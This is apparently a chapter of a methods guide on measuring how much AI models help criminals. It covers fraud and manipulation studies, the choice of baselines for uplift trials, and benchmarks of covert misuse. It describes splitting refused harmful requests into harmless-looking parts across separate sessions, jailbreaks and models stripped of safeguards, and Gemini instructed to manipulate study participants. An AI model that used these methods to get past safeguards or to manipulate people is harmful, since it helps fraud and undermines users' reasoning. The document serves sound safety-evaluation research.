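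Under one developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer tests whether a model can "uniquely enable" an essential step on the path to a catastrophe. If it can, the developer looks for barriers further along the path. The word "uniquely" makes this condition demanding, because a model that only halved the cost of the step would probably not meet it.

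### Fraud and cybercrime at the UK AI Security Institute

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, test how much practical help text models give criminals. Police and policy experts helped them choose three scenarios: romance scams, impersonating a chief executive to trick employees, and identity theft. Each scenario has versions for a lone criminal with little technical skill, a lone criminal who knows programming or security, and an organised group.

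The team divided each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and wrote an opening question and a follow-up for each stage. The model gets these twelve questions in a fixed order within one conversation. One set of questions is openly criminal, and another asks for the same information under an innocent pretext. Across 14 models, this produced 20,088 different test items, and the team ran each five times.

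Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored every reply on two six-point scales, taking the earlier conversation into account. *Actionability* is whether the reply contains material a criminal could use, and *information access* is whether it gathers information better than a web search would. GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts on actionability somewhat less than they agreed with one another (0.72 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). On information access, the two levels of agreement were about the same.

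| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: refusal, or generic information | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| 3: a draft that needs more work, or information better organised than manual research | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| 4–6: ready-to-use material, or detailed guidance and beyond | 5.6% | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave limited help, but how limited depends on who uses it. A novice may need ready-to-use material, which 5.6% of replies provided. An organised group could finish a rough draft itself, so replies that scored 3 would also count, raising the figure to 11.5%. The models responded almost identically to all three kinds of criminal, so this difference comes only from the evaluator's choice of cutoff.

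The innocent pretext raised scores by an average of 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. Mai and colleagues attribute this to decomposition, or splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. But the openly criminal version splits the crime into the same stages, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of disguising the purpose and can't show how much the splitting adds.

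Safety training made a larger difference than size. Two of the models were "uncensored", meaning that someone had retrained them to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their replies scored 4 or above on actionability. One of the two, a small Llama model, had the highest predicted actionability of all. The paper's figures suggest that these two models still produced only about a quarter of the high-scoring replies, assuming that each of the roughly thirty model configurations faced the same questions. The rest came from models that nobody had deliberately stripped of safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, however, attributes the high-scoring replies almost entirely to open-weight models (which anyone can download) with weakened or missing safeguards.

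On the ladder, this test measures usable plans and materials. It comes closer to the harm than a test that only checks for refusals, because police experts helped decide what would be useful. But it still scores only replies. The questions are fixed, so nobody follows up on a promising answer or combines it with something else, and nobody tries to deceive a victim. The comparison with web search also relies on experts' judgment, because no one did the searches.

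The two scales could also miss a bottleneck. If romance scammers mainly lack time for each victim, a model that writes mediocre messages to a hundred people at once might help them a great deal without any single reply scoring above 2. The test also covers only text, while much of the AI-related fraud in incident reports involves images and video. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, though the method can be repeated.

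### Manipulation at Google DeepMind

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured both how a model tried to influence people and whether they changed their minds. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exaggerating a danger. It calls the attempt a process harm, whether or not it works. An outcome harm occurs if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that damages their interests.

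Nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. For half of these people, the instruction also called for manipulative tactics, and for the other half it prohibited deception. All participants then rated their view again and had the chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

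The clearest outcome is the share of people who switched from the opposite side to the one the model or the cards favoured.

| | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

A second language model measured the process by checking every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one tactic in 8.8% of replies when the tested model had only a hidden goal, and in 30.3% when that model was also instructed to manipulate. But the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that chance could explain. In finance, the instruction also made no clear difference to outcomes. In health it did, but the team had not validated its automated judge for health conversations and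 did not count tactics there.

Individual tactics were no better as predictors. People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs in the model's favour. Attacks on an opposing group and attempts to cast doubt on sources such as the news media were associated with more belief change. These correlations are exploratory, and causation could run either way, since a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. But a developer who counted manipulative replies as a proxy for changed minds could easily choose the wrong model.

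Medical surrogates often fail in a similar way. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, candidate surrogates usually predict what happens to individual patients but less often predict the effect of a treatment. In the policy study, the "treatment" was the instruction to manipulate, which had a large effect on the surrogate and no clear effect on the outcome.

Measurement error may explain part of the mismatch. The automated judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Experts agreed only weakly with either, though slightly more with the judge.

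Changed opinions are themselves a surrogate for changed behaviour. Compared with the cards, conversations about policy raised the share of people who switched sides by 14 to 18 percentage points. The share who agreed to sign a petition rose by only 5 to 7 points, and the share who donated part of their bonus rose by about 2.5, which could be due to chance. In finance, the share who switched funds rose by 27 to 30 points, but the share who staked a bonus on their choice rose by 8 to 10. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because only people who began on the opposite side could switch. Even so, an evaluator who measured opinions to estimate financial losses would probably overestimate the danger.

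Akbulut and colleagues give several reasons for keeping both measures. They regard an attempt to manipulate someone as wrong even if it fails. Developers can also observe a model's behaviour reliably before release, whereas ethics rules prevent them from causing serious harm to test whether it would occur. If later work found a strong link between process and outcome, counting tactics could become a quick test for new models.

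The outcome measure is also incomplete because it counts everyone who changed their mind, including people whom the model persuaded with accurate facts. In finance, participants may have understood the choice better after a conversation than after reading cards. The process measure helps distinguish such good teaching from manipulation.

AI agents are another reason to look at the process. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent can finish a task and score well while doing harmful or costly things that a check of the final result would miss.

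### When judging the output is enough

Some outputs are harmful in themselves. A sexual image of a child is harmful whatever the person who requested it does next. A false accusation of a crime damages its target as soon as someone else reads and believes it. In these cases, an evaluator doesn't need a human trial or a baseline. The fact that the user could have made the same image with other software would not excuse generating it.

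Output tests also measure some categories of harm better than others. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five sets of safety tests and found that their scores were valid measures of concrete harms, but often not of harms that depend on values or context. The man's questions about a small town are an extreme case of the second kind.

Timing is another reason to judge outputs. A filter has to allow or block a reply before anyone has used it, so there is no outcome to measure yet. A developer who waited for proof that a type of answer had led to an attack would act only after people had been harmed. Outcome studies can still help developers decide which answers the filter should block. If a trial found that one type of answer helped novices a lot and another didn't help them at all, the developer could be strict about the first and allow the second.

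### Checking an endpoint against its threat model

1. Is the output itself the harm? If so, judge the output.
2. Does the threat model give the actor's skill, money and time, and does the threshold for success suit that actor?
3. Does the endpoint measure a step at which such people usually fail?
4. Could they reach the harm by a route that avoids this step?
5. Could the model help in a way the endpoint would miss, such as saving time or reaching more victims?
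6. Has anyone shown, for this kind of AI system, that changing the endpoint also changes something closer to the harm?
7. Which steps remain between the endpoint and the harm, and what evidence is there that they still stop people?

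## Choosing the comparison and the outside resources people may use

Uplift is a difference between two groups, so its size depends on what the comparison group may use. Suppose researchers give some people a new model and internet search for a safe stand-in task, and 40% of them finish it. The researchers also run three comparison groups.

| The comparison group has | Finish the task | Uplift from the new model | Ratio |
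|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 10% | 30 points | 4 times |
| Search and open-weight models | 25% | 15 points | 1.6 times |
| Search and the developer's previous model | 38% | 2 points | 1.05 times |

A critic could accurately report that the model quadruples people's chances, and the developer could cite the same trial just as accurately to say that it makes almost no difference.

Comparing the model with search shows how much it adds to a world without chatbots. Comparing it with open-weight models shows how much it adds to the help that will stay available whatever the developer decides, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Comparing it with the previous model shows what changes if users switch to the new version.

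Evaluators could also give the comparison group no tools, or everything on the market. Comparing against a group with no tools would reveal little about misuse, since nearly everyone who plans a crime has a phone. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore let people who work without AI use search engines, documentation and other common resources, so that the study doesn't understate what they can do. Comparing against a group with everything on the market is the most realistic option, but the comparison goes out of date whenever a company releases a better model.

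*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts these options into two types. A *pre-AI baseline* leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and the difference can decide whether a model is released. For example, a policy that allowed up to 10 points of uplift would block the invented model if uplift were measured against search, but permit it if uplift were measured against the previous model.

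Ratios also have a problem when the baseline rises. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest making trials large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. But if more than 20% of the comparison group succeeds, a fivefold increase is impossible, because more than 100% of the assisted group would have to succeed. If a developer permanently set its danger threshold at a fivefold increase, no model could reach it once better tools raised the comparison group's success rate above 20%.

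### Small increases that add up

Developers have good reasons to compare a model with what is already available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI would have few meaningful ways to intervene after releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. In assessing the model, the company therefore gave more weight than before to what it would add to existing technology, and compared it with closed models and with open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports this kind of comparison, on the grounds that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also finds that most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically.

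Some companies' safety frameworks allow them to lower their safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify deploying a model by how much risk the model adds relative to competitors.

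Comparing each new model only with the previous one can miss a large total increase in risk. Suppose 10% of people can finish a task with search alone, and each of ten successive models adds 2 points to the one before. The success rate is 12% with the first model and 30% with the tenth. Every release passes a test that allows an increase of 5 points over the previous model, yet 20 more people in every 100 can now do the task. Rival companies could produce the same result if each compared its new model with the other's latest. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope when developers of open-weight models compare each release with their last one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the image of a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

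*Open Problems* also mentions a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This rule prevents risk from building up across successive systems, as it could if each were allowed a small increase.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is also hard to do well. To have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 28% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs more than 13,000 people per group. Detecting the whole rise from 10% to 30% takes about 100 per group. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about their uplift studies, which had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size would usually find no significant difference between successive releases, and readers could mistake this for evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend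 following such a result with an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance. A trial with 110 participants could not rule out even effects much larger than 2 percentage points.

A fixed pre-AI baseline would reveal the 20 points, but it describes a world that no longer exists, and withholding the tenth model would prevent only the last 2 points. A trial with three groups, one using search, one the previous model and one the new model, gives both figures. The 2 points are relevant to whether to release this model, and the 20 points to whether society's protections against all such models are still adequate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

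If a developer's previous model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can also tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. Treating that model as unavoidable background means justifying one release by pointing to another that the same company could still reverse.

### "The information is already public"

A chatbot could make someone more dangerous even if everything it tells them is already online, because it could help them use that information. People often overlook this when they object that the chatbot reveals no new facts.

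The manual for a leaking washing machine is free, and so are hundreds of repair videos and forum threads. The owner still has to find the ones that apply to his machine (access), decide which of two contradictory threads to believe (selection), notice that he has put a seal in backwards (correction) and work out why the machine still leaks afterwards (troubleshooting). If he has a 60% chance of completing each step with a search engine, and the steps are independent, he has a 13% chance of fixing the machine. If a chatbot raises each chance to 85%, the total rises to 52%, even though all the facts were public in both cases.

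This shows only that a model could help with public information. A real model might just repeat the first search result, or confidently recommend the wrong seal. Evaluators use a comparison group to find out whether the model helps. If both groups have the same internet access, any reliable difference in success comes from what the model adds. If the groups do equally well, the objector is right about that task, that model and those people. But one researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harm doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes.

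### What the assisted group may use

A real offender would use whatever helps, so the assisted group should normally have everything the comparison group has, plus the model. If one group had only a search engine and the other only a chatbot, the trial would measure the effect of replacing search with a chatbot, which few people would do.

Whether people may use several models depends on the research question. To measure what one new release adds, researchers can give both groups all the existing models and give only the assisted group the new one. To measure what AI adds as a whole, they can give the assisted group every model and the comparison group none. The second design includes the effect of combining models, but it can't show which model caused the effect.

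Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the AI system does the task alone. Suppose 10% of people succeed with search and 40% succeed with the model. If the model alone also succeeds 40% of the time, the people may have added little to its work, and their skill may hardly matter. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the people made the result worse. Someone who gave the model the whole task would then do better than the trial's participants, so the 30 points of uplift would understate the danger.

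Vaccaro and colleagues also advise researchers to decide in advance on the conditions that could raise success, such as extra software tools, more computing time for each answer, and practice. They suggest varying these conditions where possible. A trial that gives people only a chat window for an afternoon may not show what they could do with an AI agent over a month.

### Safeguards on or off

A trial can use the model as customers get it, or a version without its safeguards. Suppose the results are as follows.

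| Group | Finish the task |
|---|---|
| Search only | 10% |
| Search and the model, safeguards on | 14% |
| Search and the model, safeguards off | 40% |

The model as sold provides 4 points of uplift, which estimates the *deployed risk*. Without safeguards it provides 30 points, which estimates the *underlying capability*. The safeguards prevent the other 26 points only as long as they keep working. A developer who measured only the deployed risk would not know how much harm a new jailbreak could make possible. Measuring only the underlying capability would overestimate the danger from the product on sale. For an open-weight model, the version without safeguards is usually the better guide, because users can remove them.

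If the safeguards are on, researchers also have to decide whether participants may try to get around them. Forbidding this would make sense for a study of ordinary customers, but a determined offender would try, and could copy a published method.

The same choice affects the baseline. OpenAI tested the rival models in its gpt-oss assessment without *malicious fine-tuning*, extra training that makes a model better at harmful tasks. An attacker could retrain those models too, so testing them as released may set the baseline too low and overstate how much a new model adds.

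Safeguards can also change during a trial. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that a model had begun refusing far more often after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone gets the update at the same time, the comparison between the groups can still be fair, but the result describes a changing product. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to keep the model version fixed, which is hard without the developer's cooperation.

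### Skill and motivation

Researchers can't recruit the attackers they worry about, so they use students, professionals or other specialists instead. Cost also affects the choice. A researcher who studied AI in legal work told Paskov and colleagues about recruiting law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Volunteers may also give up sooner than an attacker with a grudge. A bonus for success can reduce that difference but probably won't eliminate it.

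Participants' skill with AI matters as well as their skill at the task. An interviewee at an AI company expected complete beginners to show little uplift because they don't know how to use the tool, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. A trial with beginners might therefore measure uplift accurately for the week of release but underestimate it for the following year. Another interviewee complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use a newly released model a few years later, with more practice.

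To study the later situation, researchers can train everyone before the trial starts. In any trial, they can measure people's experience with AI beforehand and then randomise within each level of experience. Otherwise, most of the practised users in a small trial might end up in one group by chance, and researchers might attribute their skill to the model.

### Keeping AI out of the comparison group

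People in the comparison group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but in an AI trial they can open a chatbot on their phones. Search engines also now show AI-written answers above the links, so people may use AI without meaning to.

A trial will understate uplift if people in the comparison group secretly use the model. In the invented trial, 10% succeed with search and 40% with the model. If a quarter of the search group cheated this way and did as well as the assisted group, the search group's success rate would rise to 17.5%, and the measured uplift would fall from 30 points to 22.5.

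The researchers in the study by Paskov and colleagues suggested several remedies:

- lending people restricted laptops or blocking AI sites on the network
- keeping the two groups apart, for example by scheduling them at different times
- rewarding people who follow the rules
- offering an amnesty after the trial, so that people can admit to using AI without penalty

They also suggested removing people who break the rules, but this can introduce its own bias. Those who cheat may be the ones who were most stuck, so removing them could make the comparison group look more capable than it was.

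Researchers can either block the AI answers in search engines or leave them in and report that they did. Blocking them gives a baseline close to a pre-AI one, but few people still use a search engine without them. The baseline is more realistic if the answers stay in, though it then already includes some AI.

People sometimes refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, found this when it repeated a study of experienced programmers. From August 2025, 57 programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they wouldn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited it. The missing tasks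 were probably the ones where AI would have helped most, so the study probably underestimated AI's effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. It concluded that the results were an unreliable guide to how much AI was speeding people up.

### Comparing two models

In November 2026, METR piloted a design in which every participant has AI (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

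This was ordinary AI research work, not misuse, so the figure doesn't estimate how much Fable 5 would help anyone cause harm. It is also an early result from a pilot. But the design avoids two problems in METR's earlier study, because participants don't have to work without AI and can't hold back the tasks that suit it best. Misuse researchers could use the design with a safe stand-in task. Measuring time would suit threat models in which the actor is already capable.

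A single trial of this kind shows only what one model adds to another, so small increases can escape notice. A series of trials, each comparing a new model with the one before it, could solve this. If the next model were also 1.8 times as fast as Fable 5, it would be about 3.2 times as fast as Opus 4.6. This calculation assumes that the tasks and people are comparable across trials, and any errors multiply along with the speed-ups. Because the series would start from Opus 4.6, researchers would still need at least one study with a search-only group to compare the models with having no AI.

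New models appear faster than researchers can run trials with people. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using results from past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Researchers would run another trial as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passes a set limit. The past trials would all need the same baseline. Otherwise, the prediction would mix changes in the models with changes in the resources the comparison groups could use.

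### Average users and the most capable few

An average can hide a large effect on a few participants. Suppose each group in a trial has 100 people, ten of whom have relevant training.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 90 people without training | 8 succeed | 8 succeed |
| 10 people with training | 2 succeed | 5 succeed |
| All 100 people | 10 succeed | 13 succeed |

Uplift averages only 3 points overall but 30 points for trained people. Researchers studying ordinary work usually care about the average. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that researchers studying misuse should care more about the most dangerous, determined people, since a few of them may be enough to cause the harm.

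But ten trained people in each group are too few to draw a conclusion, because a difference of two successes against five could easily be due to chance. Searching for a capable few after the trial is also risky, because a researcher who checks 20 subgroups at the 5% level should expect about one to look significant even if the model helped nobody. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore asks researchers to name the subgroups in advance and recruit enough people to compare them.

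The two sets of guidance disagree about how much evidence to require. Vaccaro and colleagues use the usual 5% significance level and prefer lenient corrections when a study tests many things at once, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* sets the level at 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. A result with a p-value of 0.02 would meet only the first standard. For a developer deciding whether to add precautions before a release, the more lenient standard seems right, since the precautions can be relaxed if a larger trial finds nothing. The stricter standard suits general scientific claims about AI's effects on people's abilities.

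Whichever standard researchers use, readers need to know which comparison they made. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that system cards often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a long planning exercise. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template sentence that names the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the comparison and the length of the study. For the invented trial, it might begin: "Among students with no relevant training, two weeks with the new model with its safeguards off raised success from 10% to 40%, compared with search without AI answers." Readers can then tell that the 30-point gain wasn't measured for trained specialists, for the model as sold, or against people who already have an open-weight model.

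## Automated tests that score the combined result

Automated tests are quicker than trials with people because software takes the user's place. A program asks a model a series of questions, combines the answers and attempts the whole task. The evaluator scores only the final result, so the test can detect harm even when no single reply is harmful. The leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues also counts combined answers, but it scores changes in belief, while these tests score a finished answer or product.

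### Three conditions on a question

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built such a test in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) and have since revised it to cover newer models. They call it Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses because they also use it to test stateful monitoring.

These automated tests simulate a user with two models. One is a weak model without safeguards that runs on the user's own computer, and the other is a capable commercial model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model takes the user's role, sending questions to the commercial model and combining the answers.

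uplift = (weak model's score with the guarded model's help) − (weak model's score alone)

This difference is only informative if each question meets three conditions.

- Weak models fail it. If the weak model already scored 85% alone, the guarded model could add at most 15 points, however much it helped.
- Guarded models refuse it. If they answered it directly, the user would have no reason to combine harmless answers, and the test would reveal nothing about safeguards.
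- Capable models without safeguards can answer it. Otherwise a low score could mean that the safeguards worked, or just that no model knew the answer.

Older tests rarely met all three conditions. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and open-weight models without safeguards could solve most existing safety tasks. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, most of the models they tried scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak, so the test couldn't distinguish a dangerous model from a weak one. WMDP, another leading test, made up of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, failed the second condition because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing.

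### From 4,800 candidates to 50

Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful and more difficult. They then applied one filter for each condition.

| Stage | Questions left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 4,800 | |
| Three capable models agree on the answer | 4,042 | 84% |
| Guarded models refuse | 1,227 | 30% |
| Weak models usually answer wrongly | 50 | 4% |

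An appendix gives a different starting total, 7,500 candidates from three rounds of generation, but it also ends with 50 biology questions. The team made a separate set of 15 cybersecurity questions.

The last filter kept questions that the weak models got wrong in at least four runs out of five. A model guessing blindly among four options would fail that often on about 63% of questions. The weak models did so on only about 4%, so they must have known or worked out most of the answers that guarded models had refused to give. A test of all 1,227 refused questions would have looked strict but left little room for uplift.

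To check that the 50 questions were difficult, Brown and colleagues compared ten models' ranking on them with the same models' ranking on biology ability, estimated from three existing question sets. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means that the two orders are identical. For the biology questions in WMDP, it was only 0.11. Ten models make a small sample, and some of the agreement on the 50 questions comes from the filters, which select questions that capable models can answer and weak ones can't. Still, the low correlation for WMDP suggests that a model's score on those questions is a poor measure of its biology ability.

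On the finished questions, models that refused nearly every direct request still gave substantial help through answers that each appeared harmless. As a control, the team had the weak model answer its own series of questions, with no guarded model involved. It scored between 28% and 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the help came from the guarded models rather than the procedure.

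The uplift depended heavily on the baseline. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, answered 73% of the questions alone, and adding GPT-5 made no difference. The measured gain was far larger for Llama 3.1 405B, another open-weight model, but it is probably too high. Llama scored low on its own partly because it refused some questions, and an attacker could remove those refusals. Questions that were too hard for small open-weight models will also become easier for newer ones, so evaluators have to repeat the last filter to keep the test useful.

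### Partial credit for a reassembled product

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) scored a finished product instead of multiple-choice answers. They chose two scenarios, phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords) and making an improvised incendiary weapon. They divided each task into parts in advance, and a software agent playing the attacker worked through them with the model under test. They then put together the output from all the sessions, and another model checked the combined result against a list of components.

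score = components present ÷ components on the list

A result with five of eight components scores 62.5%. Isak and Dressman gave partial credit because they wanted to detect people who build up a capability slowly, and a pass-or-fail mark would treat someone who had nearly everything the same as someone who had nothing.

The study tested nine models and delivered the same parts in three ways: in one prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions with no shared history. Each combination of model, scenario and delivery was run 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

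| Delivery | Average result |
|---|---|
| One prompt | 18.7% |
| One conversation | 26% |
| Separate sessions | 37.4% |

These figures appear to be average partial credit, although the paper calls them attack success rates and mentions a 50% threshold, which could suggest the share of runs that produced at least half the components. The paper also reports how often each model produced each component, and those results average about 27%, the same as the average of the three figures in the table. On this reading, the 37% for separate sessions means that the models produced a little over a third of the listed components on average, not that 37% of the attacks succeeded.

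Isak and Dressman suggest that safeguards recognise the purpose more easily when the whole task is visible at once. In line with this, refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the sessions were separate, and a larger share came from agents that lacked something an earlier step should have supplied. However, the comparison with a single prompt may not be entirely fair, because the attacking agent could continue each separate conversation until that part was finished. Some of the increase may therefore come from extra attempts.

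Splitting a request across separate sessions made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, but this doesn't show that they were safe. A model will show no gap between one prompt and many sessions if it always refuses, or if it helps however the request arrives. Averaged over all three ways of delivering the request, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest phishing score of the nine models, at about 40%.

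The test also lacks a baseline. Isak and Dressman didn't measure how many components the attacking agent could have produced with a search engine or a weak model, so their scores don't measure uplift. An evaluator could repeat the runs with a weak model and subtract its score from the tested model's, as Brown and colleagues did.

### When the answer key is wrong

Brown and colleagues accepted an answer as correct if DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all gave it. This method costs little and avoids showing dangerous questions to many experts, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of four-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different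 companies.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the simpler case in which two models judge whether a claim is true. The probability that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%.

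Using models from different families did little to solve this when Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

Filtering for difficulty can raise the share of questions with wrong answers in the answer key. The last filter keeps questions on which weak models' answers differ from the key, and they may differ because the key is wrong. If the key were wrong on 25 of the 1,227 refused questions (about 2%) and ten of those passed the filter, they would make up a fifth of the final 50.

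A real expert would lose marks on those ten questions, while a model that shared the mistake would gain them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, models weaker than that one looked better than they were, and stronger ones looked worse. A faulty key could therefore hide how much a new, more capable model helps. It could also inflate the scores of models related to those that wrote it, such as Qwen3-235B in the baseline comparison. Having specialists check the final 50 answers would be much cheaper than having them write the whole test.

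### Fifty questions with four options

A test with 50 questions can detect large effects but not small ones. If a model answers 25 correctly, a 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 37% to 63%. Two models that score ten points apart could easily rank in the opposite order on another 50 questions of the same kind.

The usual formula for error bars also works badly on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails all 50 questions on a test, the formula gives an error of zero, which implies that the model's true success rate is exactly 0%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, would put the true rate between 0% and 7%.

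Repeating the same questions doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 50 of them. Brown and colleagues ran most tests five times and reported margins of two to three points for most results, which probably leave out most of that uncertainty. With five runs and a success rate near 50%, the standard error would be about 3 points if every question were equally hard, and about 7 if the model got the same questions right in every run.

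Multiple choice also causes errors in the other direction, because a model can pick the right option without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gave three models only the answer options from WMDP's biology questions. All three still chose correctly on 405 questions, about 32% of the set, compared with fewer than 2% if they had guessed independently. Brown and colleagues started from WMDP. Their filters would remove shortcuts that weak models can spot, but subtler ones might survive.

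If the evaluator deletes the questions and leaves the four options, a model that uses shortcuts would still score well above 25%. Shortcuts can hide uplift by raising the baseline, or create apparent uplift by raising a capable model's score. Real users wouldn't get that uplift, because they don't start with four options, one of which is correct. Guessing inflates scores even without shortcuts. A model that knew the answers to a third of the questions and guessed the rest would score 50% on average.

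### Weights and thresholds

Isak and Dressman weight every component equally and count half the components as success, and they acknowledge that both choices are conventions. Suppose a harm requires four components. Anyone can get three of them from a search engine, but most people fail at the fourth.

| | Equal weights | 70% of the weight on the hard component |
|---|---|---|
| Model A supplies the three easy components | 75% | 30% |
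| Model B supplies only the hard one | 25% | 70% |

With equal weights and a 50% threshold, the evaluator would flag Model A and clear Model B, even though Model B supplies the part that people lack. Reporting each component separately avoids this problem and shows whether a high score comes from things that were already easy to get.

A threshold can also exaggerate a small change or hide a large one. If the threshold were four components out of eight and separate sessions raised every run from three components to four, the average score would rise by 12.5 percentage points, but the pass rate would jump from 0% to 100%. If they raised every run from four components to eight, the pass rate would not change. Evaluators can vary the threshold to check whether their conclusion depends on it.

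If items are poorly chosen, an empty result can receive credit. Two of the phishing items, for example, are satisfied when something is absent. GPT-5.6 Sol produced none of the other six components in any phishing run, but it received credit for each absence item in 21.7% of runs, for an average score of about 5%. An evaluator can find such items by scoring an empty file.

### AI judges

In both papers, software decides whether each component is present. Brown and colleagues only need to match a letter to an answer key, while Isak and Dressman need a language model to assess a reassembled product, which leaves much more room for error.

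*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested AI safety judges on 6,642 replies that people had labelled. Another AI judge had marked all of these replies as harmful, but people labelled only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the tested judges were on average only slightly better than a coin toss. The judges had performed well on ordinary replies, but jailbreaks, unfamiliar models and ambiguous subjects changed the kind of text they had to assess.

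Such errors usually inflate success rates, especially when the attacker can keep trying. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful, there is an 87% chance that it will mark at least one of 100 harmless replies that way. A reported success rate that rises with the number of attempts may partly reflect the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of replies marked harmful that really are. A reported rate of 40% with a precision of 50% becomes 20%.

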